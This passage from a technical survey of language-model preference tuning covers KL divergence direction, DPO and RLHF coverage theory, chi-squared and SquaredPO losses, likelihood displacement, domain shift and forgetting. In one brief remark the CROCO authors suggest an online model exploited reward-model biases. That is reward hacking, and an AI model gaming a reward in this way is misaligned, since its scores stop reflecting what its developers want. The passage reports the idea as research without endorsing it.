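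| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 |

This result led researchers to see reverse KL as the accurate option and forward KL as the diverse one. But if accuracy here means ranking test pairs correctly, as is usual for DPO, guessing would score 50%, so the forward-KL model had learned little about the preferences. Its outputs may have been varied only because it stayed close to the reference model. Comparing the two divergences across several values of $\beta$, matched for accuracy, would show whether the variety comes from forward KL itself or from staying close to the reference.

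### Newer evidence from verifiable rewards

Much later work trains models on problems whose answers a program can check, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the natural target is then the reference restricted to correct answers. The tilted target approaches this restricted target as $\beta$ falls. A trainer cannot minimise reverse KL to the restricted target directly, because reverse KL is infinite for any model that ever gives a wrong answer, while forward KL remains finite.

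The usual algorithm for such tasks is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. It often makes a model more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attribute this decline to reverse KL, or to the absence of any divergence penalty, and propose a method called DPH-RL.

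DPH-RL first gives the starting model eight attempts at every training problem. Training then minimises only a divergence from the starting model on the problems that model nearly always solves, and maximises only the reward on the rest. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on BIRD, a benchmark of SQL database queries. Spider is another SQL benchmark, and the last column averages multi-attempt scores on six sets of mathematics problems.

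| Method | BIRD, one attempt | BIRD, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

On BIRD, forward KL did no better than reverse KL, and neither restored the original 16-attempt score. Forward KL did keep much more of the starting model's ability than reverse KL on the other benchmarks.

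The direction of the KL divergence may not explain the difference between DPH-RL and its reverse-KL baseline. DPH-RL estimates forward KL on correct responses that the starting model wrote before training, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning on those responses. The reverse-KL baseline has no separate rehearsal set like this. A fairer test would apply both directions to the same problems, but forward KL would still naturally use stored responses from the starting model, while reverse KL would use fresh ones from the policy being trained.

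Other experiments give conflicting results on which direction of KL works better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better on mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL worked much better, but its reference was a copy of the current policy modified to protect unlikely tokens. The best direction may depend on whether the reference is worth copying closely.

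f-GRPO, from Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, sounds like a further test of the penalty but uses divergences for something else. It estimates the divergence between responses with above-average and below-average rewards, and trains the policy to separate them. Haldar and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, repeated training concentrates the policy on responses with the maximum reward.

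When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on one of three mathematics datasets, the six f-GRPO variants averaged between 37.5% and 38.6% across five benchmarks, compared with 37.4% for GRPO. The Jensen–Shannon variant ranked best or joint best in four of six combinations of model and dataset, but the KL variant ranked below GRPO in two. These are single-attempt scores, so they do not show whether f-GRPO preserves variety.

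### Where the variety goes

If the KL penalty were the main cause of narrow output, diversity would fall mostly at the stages that use it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured where diversity falls in Olmo 3, whose developers released the model after every stage of training. They compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, sampling 16 responses per prompt and measuring how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives each change as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

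| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | one stage | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced diversity the most, although it minimises forward KL. Narrow data probably caused this, as in Zucchet and Linderman's entropy measurements, since the Think data came from only two teacher models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model, and training it on more varied sources recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. DPO then removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, which had less left.

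The reinforcement learning stage of the Think version had no KL penalty, and diversity rose slightly during that stage. RL-Zero applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model and kept nearly all of that model's diversity, although it improved less on some tasks. Judges preferred its creative writing to the base model's only about half the time, while Think and Instruct won more than 97% of their comparisons.

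Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 83% of the drop remained on a test of instruction following, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. The three versions also differ in several ways at once, so the study cannot show exactly how much of the drop is due to data and how much to method.

Preference tuning's tilted target multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that depends on its reward, so an answer that supervised fine-tuning has made rare stays rare compared with equally rewarded alternatives. This suggests that changing the penalty at the DPO stage would not restore it.

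### Adversarial imitation without preferences

A developer may have good example responses but no comparisons between responses. In *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), Sun and van der Schaar treat this case as imitation learning and connect it to the divergences used in robotics. Supervised fine-tuning on the examples minimises forward KL, whereas training the model on an AIRL-style reward can minimise reverse KL. This reward comes from a discriminator that compares the examples with the model's own responses.

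If people or a stronger model wrote the examples, the discriminator can recognise their style without learning what makes them good. Sun and van der Schaar therefore train their reward model to distinguish responses the language model wrote before supervised fine-tuning from those it wrote afterwards. Both sets come from versions of the same model, so the differences between them are more likely to reflect what the model learned from the examples.

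Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the discriminator. They take a method that learns a reward and a policy together and rewrite it as ordinary next-token training plus a term that links the values of successive tokens. Even on a fixed dataset with no newly generated text, this gave a better trade-off between task performance and diversity than ordinary fine-tuning. The model did not train on its own prefixes in that setting, so the extra term must have helped it use the same examples better.

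When the desired distribution is known exactly, the reward doesn't need a learned discriminator either. *MaD-RL* (2026) trains models to produce answers with specified frequencies, and estimates the current probability of each answer by counting the model's answers. If $u$ is the target probability divided by the model's probability, the reward is $u-1$ for forward KL and $\log u$ for reverse KL. Apart from a constant, these are the correct multipliers from *OPD+*.

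## Offline preference data and the responses it leaves out

RLHF and DPO have the same target policy, but RLHF uses responses the model writes during training, while ordinary DPO is offline, meaning it relies only on a dataset collected beforehand. That dataset usually holds two responses per prompt. The model could give far more, and the probabilities of those other responses do not appear in the DPO loss.

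### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. Annotators compared only the first two and preferred the first. Policies A and B below both give the first answer a higher probability than the second, consistent with the annotators' preference, but B almost always gives the third answer.

| Policy | First answer | Second | Third | DPO margin | Reverse KL to reference |
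|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.585 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.0098 | 0.0001 | 0.9901 | 4.585 | 4.51 |

The margin is the first answer's log-ratio minus the second's. Both policies make the first answer 98 times as likely as the second, so both have a margin of log 98 and, at $\beta=0.1$, a loss of 0.490. More comparisons of the same two answers would not distinguish the two policies.

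The objective from which DPO is derived does distinguish the two policies. At $\beta=0.1$, its reverse-KL penalty is 0.06 units of reward for policy A and 0.45 for policy B. But in the DPO loss, the penalty enters only through the log-ratios of answers in the dataset, so it does not limit the probability of the third answer.

RLHF can break the tie because its reward model also scores the third answer. If that score equals the first answer's, the RLHF target gives the third answer 2% of the time. Policy B becomes the target if the third answer scores 0.85 higher than the first, which under the Bradley–Terry model means people would prefer the third answer to the first 70% of the time. The comparisons do not show which score is right, so the outcome depends on how the reward model generalises.

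### Measuring coverage

The coverage coefficient measures how far a policy relies on responses that the reference rarely gives:

$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The coefficient is 1 for the reference itself, 1.95 for policy A and 98 for policy B. A policy that always gives the third answer has a coefficient of 100, the highest possible here. Subtracting 1 from the coefficient gives the chi-squared divergence, with the reference in the denominator.

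The coefficient limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when a policy moves away from the reference. Suppose the reward model is right about the first two answers but wrong by 0.5 about the third. The reference gives the third answer 1% of the time, so the root-mean-square error on the reference's answers is 0.05. If a policy always gives the third answer, the error on its answers is 0.5, which is 10 times as large. That factor of 10 is the square root of the policy's coefficient.

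A guarantee based on all-policy coverage depends on the highest coefficient of any policy the learner could choose, here 100. A guarantee based on single-policy coverage depends only on the coefficient of the policy one wants to match, which is 2.02 if that policy always gives the first answer. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy typically grows in proportion to the coefficient, so the all-policy guarantee requires about 50 times as many. A single-policy guarantee also ensures that the learner does not end up much worse than the reference, whose coefficient is 1.

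### What an online penalty guarantees

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that DPO and RLHF need different kinds of coverage. They measure coverage by the largest ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ instead of the average. Let $C_{\text{glo}}$ be the largest such ratio for any policy, and $C_{\text{near}}$ the largest among policies within a fixed reverse KL of the reference. If $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared reward error on the reference's responses, the shortfalls in the KL-regularised objective $J$ satisfy

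$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})=O\big(C_{\text{near}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

DPO has no guarantee without global coverage. In the proof, the reference policy gives the third of three answers zero probability, and DPO slightly underestimates the rewards of the other two. If it underestimates both by 0.05 at $\beta=0.1$, each receives only 61% of its correct probability. The remaining 39% goes to the third answer, which makes the reverse KL infinite. A real language model gives every response some probability, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is finite, but a single 50-token response with a probability of one in ten per token makes it at least $10^{50}$.

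If an RLHF reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, moving away from the reference policy can gain at most $2R$ in reward, so the best policy's reverse KL from the reference is at most $2R/\beta$. Song and colleagues do not assume a similar bound for DPO, because its implied reward is a log-ratio, which has no natural limit.

The theorem helps only when this distance limit excludes some badly covered policies. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is a reverse KL of 20. In the three-answer example, the policy that always gives the third answer has a reverse KL of only 4.6, so every policy falls within the limit and RLHF needs as much coverage as DPO.

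Coverage can also be very poor when the reverse KL is small. Moving 20% of the probability to a response that the reference gives one time in a million produces a reverse KL of 2.3 and a coverage coefficient of about 40,000. If the reference gives that response one time in a trillion, the reverse KL is only 5.0, but the coefficient is 40 billion. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats coverage as a separate assumption, even though its method limits reverse KL.

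Song and colleagues tested the missing penalty with a method called HyPO, which adds a reverse-KL penalty to the DPO loss. HyPO estimates this penalty from responses the model generates during training, which need no preference labels. The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts, judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
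| Pythia-1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

With a reverse KL of 69, a typical summary is about $10^{30}$ times as likely under the tuned model as under the reference, even though no summary was longer than 53 tokens. The online penalty reduced this ratio by a factor of about 500 million and also improved the summaries. PPO still had a higher win rate in an earlier study with a similar setup, so the missing penalty probably explains only part of DPO's disadvantage.

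### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Another remedy keeps training offline and changes the divergence. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak a penalty for responses the data barely cover. Their method, χPO, replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with

$$\phi(w)=w+\log w,\qquad w=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

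This is the derivative of $\tfrac12(w-1)^2+w\log w$, so the penalty is a chi-squared divergence plus a reverse KL. The KL term is needed because chi-squared alone does not produce a DPO-style loss.

In the three-answer example, the margins become about 6.5 for policy A and 4.6 for policy B. The linear term adds 1.96 to A's margin, because A nearly doubles the first answer's probability, but only 0.02 to B's. At $\beta=0.1$ the losses are 0.419 for A and 0.489 for B, so A now has the lower loss.

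Other policies still have the same χPO loss as A, such as one with probabilities of about 0.0099, 0.000015 and 0.9901. Huang and colleagues exclude such policies by assuming that a policy's implied rewards, $\beta\phi(w)$, stay within a limited range. This policy's implied rewards differ by as much as 11.4, compared with 0.65 for A. The same kind of limit would be much less effective under DPO, where B's implied rewards differ by only 1.3. The practical version of χPO clips the margin between the two responses in each training pair, which does not restrict responses outside the dataset.

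Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R$, implied rewards differ by at most $V$, and the learner chooses among $|\Pi|$ policies using $n$ comparisons. If these include the best policy under the mixed penalty, then for a suitable $\beta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward without a penalty, and $\pi^*$ can be any policy one wants to match. The bound depends only on how well the data covers that policy. But the best $\beta$ depends on the unknown coefficient $C^{\pi^*}$, and a general choice of $\beta$ gives a weaker bound, proportional to $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root.

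The guarantee comes from limiting how much the optimal policy can raise the probability of rare responses. Under reverse KL, the ratio $w$ can reach about $e^{R/\beta}$, while under the mixed penalty it is at most about $1+R/\beta$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limits are roughly 22,000 and 11. If a reward model mistakenly scores the third answer 1 and the others 0, the RLHF target gives the third answer 99.6% of the time and the χPO target 8.7%. The tighter limit is a disadvantage when the reward model is right and the rare answer is better. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 raises the third answer's probability under the χPO target to 93%.

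Huang and colleagues also construct a case in which DPO cannot match this trade-off. The reference model gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons in the data. A fourth answer, also worth 0, has the remaining probability. The learner knows everything except which rare answer is worth 1. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the learner may then choose the wrong one.

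If it does, at $\beta=0.05$ DPO gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.02. It also cuts the safe answer's probability from 50% to 4%, even though the safe answer is the better of the two in the data. At the same $\beta$, χPO gives the safe answer more than 99% of the time and earns 0.497. DPO does much better at $\beta\approx0.14$, its best setting here, but its average reward is still about ten times as far below 0.5 as χPO's is at $\beta=0.05$.

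### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement. It occurs when the preference loss falls but so does the average log-probability of the preferred responses. It is benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Razin and colleagues found displacement even when they trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the words that gained probability included "No" and "Never".

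Their explanation starts from how a model scores each possible next token, which is by multiplying the token's vector by the model's internal representation of the prefix. DPO shifts that representation in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes", and that "No" is preferred to "Never". The difference is then +1, and shifting the representation by +1 changes the three logits by −2, −1 and +1. "No" gains on "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains even more.

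For longer responses, Razin and colleagues added up the model's internal representations over each response and measured how similar the sums were for the two responses in a comparison. They trained separately on sets of 512 comparisons with different levels of similarity. The preferred responses lost more probability in sets where the paired responses were more similar by this measure. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this drop.

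The effect can partly undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt in a set, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

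Training on only the 5% of comparisons with the least similar responses raised the refusal rate above its starting point and worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss. The models had written the original training responses themselves, so sampling responses from the reference model is not enough to prevent displacement if training on the comparisons moves the model in an unhelpful direction.

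Filtering discards comparisons that may still be useful. Chen and colleagues instead make small random changes to the model and check whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. They combine the results into an update without applying the DPO loss to pairs with similar likelihoods.

Displacement can also be desirable. Song and colleagues describe three responses whose features lie along a line, where the best response, at the far end, is missing from the data. If the middle response is preferred to the first, a linear model can infer that the third is better still. Starting from equal probabilities, the model might raise the third response to 87% and lower the middle one to 12%, so the preferred response loses probability to a better one. The same kind of extrapolation caused DPO's failure in Huang and colleagues' four-answer example.

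### Divergences that resist displacement

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace displacement to the penalty function $f$. They first show that $f$ need not be convex. Under mild smoothness conditions, $f$ produces a DPO-style loss if and only if its slope goes to minus infinity as $w$ approaches zero.

A partial penalty, which counts only the responses in the dataset, leads to exactly the same loss as the full penalty, so minimising the loss could equally well solve either problem. When the dataset holds two responses per prompt, some response outside it is likely to have a reward at least as high as those in it. In that case, if $f$ is lowest at $w=c$, with $c$ no greater than 1, the best policy under the partial penalty gives each response in the dataset at most $c$ times its reference probability.

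For DPO, $f(w)=w\log w$ is lowest at $1/e$, so the preferred and rejected responses can both end up with at most 37% of their original probability. For χPO, the limit is 57%. Only an $f$ that is lowest at $w=1$ or above avoids this forced decrease.

Pipano and colleagues chose $f(w)=\tfrac12(\log w)^2$, which has its minimum at $w=1$, and named the method SquaredPO. Its loss replaces DPO's $\log w$ with $(\log w)/w$. This works like DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each response, which becomes ten times as large when the response's probability falls to a tenth of its reference probability.

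They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences between Reddit summaries. The table gives win rates against the model before training, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method | $f$ is lowest at | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.37 | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| χPO | 0.57 | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| SquaredPO | 1 | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

The ranking of the methods after four epochs matches the theory, but no method made the model much better than it was before training. SquaredPO's main advantage was that extra training did not make the model worse. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings throughout, so tuning the other methods might improve their results.

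SquaredPO also reduced displacement, though preferred responses still lost some probability. Of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing probability in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition is necessary but not that it is sufficient. In the three-answer example, SquaredPO's margins are about 193 for policy A and 41,900 for policy B. If the first answer always wins, the loss is therefore lower for B, which almost always gives the answer missing from the comparisons. The stronger pull towards the reference may keep training from reaching such a policy, but the loss does not rule it out.

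### New labels for new responses

Developers can also collect preferences on the model's own responses during training. In on-policy DPO, the current model writes a batch of response pairs, an annotator labels them, and the model trains on the new comparisons before writing the next batch. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show how this improves coverage. The first batch moves the model part of the way towards the target, so the model writes good responses more often and the next batch is more informative.

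They use a coverage coefficient $C$ based on the features of responses. Let $R$ limit the distance between the reference and the target in parameter space, and let $\varepsilon$ be the error allowed at the end. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons required is

$$n_{\text{offline}}\ge\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

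With $C=10{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the offline figure is 100 million comparisons and the on-policy figure is 250,000. The offline bound is for the worst case, but it applies to every method that uses only comparisons sampled from the reference. Poor coverage still affects the start of on-policy training, because the first batch must contain at least about $C$ comparisons.

The proof assumes a simplified softmax policy with fixed features and an annotator whose labels follow the true preferences. If another AI model supplies the labels, training converges to that model's preferences, including its mistakes.

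Carefully chosen offline responses can give much of the same benefit. Kim and colleagues describe a sampler that mixes the current model's responses with a fixed set designed to cover all directions in feature space. In theory, this method no longer depends on the reference's coverage and needs only two rounds of training. The design requires known features and a calculation for every prompt, which would be difficult for a real language model.

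They also warn against using the latest policy as the new reference in each round. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so five rounds at $\beta=0.1$ have the same target as one round at $\beta=0.02$.

### Does coverage explain the gap?

Online methods often beat offline ones even when they collect no new preferences. In standard RLHF, the reward model learns from the same comparisons that DPO would use, so its scores for new responses add no information about what people want.

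In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF and DPO can produce the same policy from the same dataset, whatever its size or coverage. The proof assumes that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, that the policy class contains the best solution, and that training finds the exact optimum. The first assumption does not hold in Song and colleagues' separation between RLHF and DPO, because they limit the reward model's scores but not the rewards implied by DPO.

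Swamy and colleagues tested whether a gap remains in practice by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with DPO as the optimiser for both offline and online training. For the online version, a model wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model trained on the original comparisons ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The online version beat the offline version by 10 to 12 percentage points across a range of dataset sizes.

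They doubt that coverage or weak regularisation fully explains this gap, because adding a reverse-KL penalty to DPO does not make it match full online training, some methods without a reference policy perform well, and their online and offline versions of DPO used the same penalty. The last point is weaker than it looks, because DPO's penalty acts only on the responses in its training data. The online version trained on the model's own summaries, while the offline version trained on other models' summaries.

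Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. They compare this to a maze, where checking that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall is easier than knowing which way to turn at every junction. A reward model scores the finished response, but DPO's implied reward is a sum over tokens, so learning it means learning the right choice at every prefix. Online training first learns a simple reward function and then searches only for policies that do well under it.

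Several results fit this account. Separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implied rewards. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries nearly as well as reward models of the policy's size. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which suggests the advantage did not come simply from having more training examples.

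Swamy and colleagues also removed the difference in difficulty between judging a summary and writing one, in two ways. When they limited summaries to two words, a round of online training after DPO improved the win rate by at most about one point. When the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human summary, the online round brought no improvement. Calculating that overlap for a new post requires the human summary, and anyone who has that summary can copy it, so judging is no easier than writing.

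Neither test rules out other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and coverage theory would also predict a smaller gap. The ROUGE-L reward model may have been too inaccurate to provide useful feedback. A more direct test would keep response length and the difficulty of the reward fixed, and vary only how many of the good responses appear in the offline data.

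## New domains and lost skills after tuning

Research on imitation learning suggests two predictions about tuned language models. DAgger helped robots by training them in the states they reached themselves, so a language model trained on its own outputs might handle unfamiliar prompts better. This prediction goes beyond the theory, because DAgger's guarantee covers unfamiliar prefixes but not new kinds of prompt. The use of a reference policy also suggests that a model will keep more of its old skills if it stays close to its starting point.

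In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found early evidence that RLHF generalises better than supervised fine-tuning to inputs unlike the training data, but makes outputs less varied. The two methods differ in both their training signal and who writes the training text, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

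### From Reddit posts to news articles

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B in one domain and tested them in another. The models moved from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news articles, from answering engineering questions to answering cooking questions, and from prompts about cybercrime to prompts about violence and physical harm.

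The study compared supervised fine-tuning with three offline preference methods (DPO, KTO and ORPO) and two online ones (PPO and GRPO). KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad. ORPO adds a preference term to the fine-tuning loss and needs no reference model. GPT-5-nano judged whether each summary was better than a human-written one.

The table gives win rates for Llama when all its training data came from Reddit. DPO, PPO and GRPO started from the fine-tuned model.

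| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

The gap was 25.7 points for ORPO and 38.0 for KTO without prior fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialise too much in the training domain. They argue that offline training keeps reinforcing whatever distinguishes the preferred responses in a fixed dataset, while online training uses new responses as the model changes, and the KL penalty limits how far the model moves.

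However, DPO, PPO and GRPO were within two points of one another on news articles, so DPO's large gap comes from doing much better on Reddit posts. PPO's negative gap is not a good sign, because PPO lowered the fine-tuned model's win rate on Reddit posts by 15 points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute that drop partly to unstable training.

The OLMo results show more clearly why the gap can mislead. When OLMo was fine-tuned on news summaries and then trained on Reddit preferences, DPO's gap was 30.6 points and GRPO's was 15.9, yet DPO had the higher win rate on news, at 60.4% against 52.1%. With Reddit data alone, DPO's gap was only about one point, against 8.3 for GRPO. The summarisation results therefore give more support to the claim that offline methods gain most in their own domain than to the claim that online methods do better in a new one.

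### Cooking questions and violent requests

On the question-answering task, no gap exceeded about eight points in either direction. Llama did 6.8 points better on cooking than on engineering before any training, and GRPO left that difference nearly unchanged. Models trained on engineering questions often answered cooking questions in the style of an engineer, and the judge did not catch some of these failures to adapt. Win rates for these models were three to four points lower with a judge instructed to penalise this.

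Karouzos and colleagues measured safety as the share of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime preferences raised Llama's score on violence prompts from 32.9% to only 39.5%. Among OLMo models tuned without preference data on violence, KTO, an offline method, had the best score on violence prompts, at 76.5%. Training on the model's own outputs had no clear advantage in these tests.

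Data from the new domain helped much more. In a method called pseudo-labelling, a larger model answers prompts from the new domain, and training treats its answers as better than the original ones in the dataset. This raised Llama's win rate on news to 83.4% with supervised fine-tuning and 78.5% with DPO. When the larger model summarized Reddit posts instead, DPO reached only 62.9% on news, so most of the improvement came from the domain rather than the quality of the larger model's writing. A tenth of the data worked about as well as all of it. These results fit the coverage theorems, in which the responses represented in the data limit what a learner can reliably learn.

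Pseudo-labelling also made the summaries more alike. The offline methods with pseudo-labels scored 0.07–0.08 for variety of meaning, compared with 0.22 for PPO, 0.25 for GRPO and 0.46 for Llama fine-tuned on Reddit data. About 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries followed one template, beginning "The article discusses". The larger model used this template at nearly the same rate, but only about 0.2% of human summaries did.

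Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, offer a possible reason why DPO affects responses to new prompts. They measured which part of each DPO update moved a model towards the responses it would give at the end of training. On familiar kinds of prompt, this was mainly the part that makes preferred responses more likely. On related but new prompts, the part that makes rejected responses less likely became the main contributor later in training. The measurement does not show whether the final responses were good.

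### Stored responses and an outside reward model

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports a case where online training did worse. EuroLLM-9B wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts in seven languages, and a separate reward model scored them. The DPO training then used pairs of the highest-scoring response and one that scored about two standard deviations below the average.

This DPO method raised average scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were not in the tuning data. Supervised fine-tuning on translated examples lowered them by 5.2 to 8.2 points. However, supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate 40 times as high, which may explain some of the drop. In Piskorz and colleagues' distillation experiments, the learning rate determined how much models forgot.

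A better test of the data source kept DPO but replaced EuroLLM's responses with those of a smaller model, aya-3B. In the multilingual setting, the average improvement across the seven training languages was about 0.4 points with EuroLLM's own responses and 0.2 with aya-3B's. The difference is small, and aya-3B is also the weaker model, so the quality of the responses may have changed along with their source.

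On Danish tasks, offline DPO improved EuroLLM's score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO left it within 0.2 points of where it started. Zhang and colleagues argue that the online model learned to exploit biases in the reward model, but they did not measure this. They call the result suggestive because they tried only one online method, on one language, and generated 16 responses per prompt with it instead of 64.

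EuroLLM also generated the offline responses, so this experiment compares stored responses with fresh ones, not a model's own responses with those from another source. In distillation, Zhao, Fu and colleagues also found that stored student responses usually worked better than fresh ones. A model's own responses can therefore be useful without being regenerated throughout training, at least when the aim is to learn the new task.

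### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

The evidence on old skills more consistently favours training on the model's own outputs. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. For each task they trained many models, some with supervised fine-tuning and some with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used a reward based only on whether the model succeeded, with no KL penalty.

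The language models were then tested on six unrelated benchmarks, and the robot on opening and closing drawers. With reinforcement learning, these scores hardly changed as the model improved on its new task. When supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task, the other scores had fallen much more, especially after training on mathematics. Different learning rates are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the ranges tried for the two methods overlapped.

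Shenfeld and colleagues needed thousands of training runs to find out what predicts forgetting, so they built a toy task that takes little compute. A small network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to show whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by naming any digit of the same kind. For a picture of an 8, "4" was a correct answer. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

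Many policies are perfectly accurate at this task, and some are much further from the starting network than others. The forward KL from the starting network to the tuned one, measured on pictures of digits, predicted forgetting best. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explained.

| What changed | $R^2$ in the toy task |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
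| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Network weights, by several measures | 0.34–0.58 |
| Internal activations, by two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

The runs with reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning fell on the same curve. For the language models, the same kind of fit with forward KL had an $R^2$ of 0.71. Measuring forward KL requires only prompts from the new task, so a developer can do it without listing every skill the model might lose.

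### Why reinforcement learning stays close

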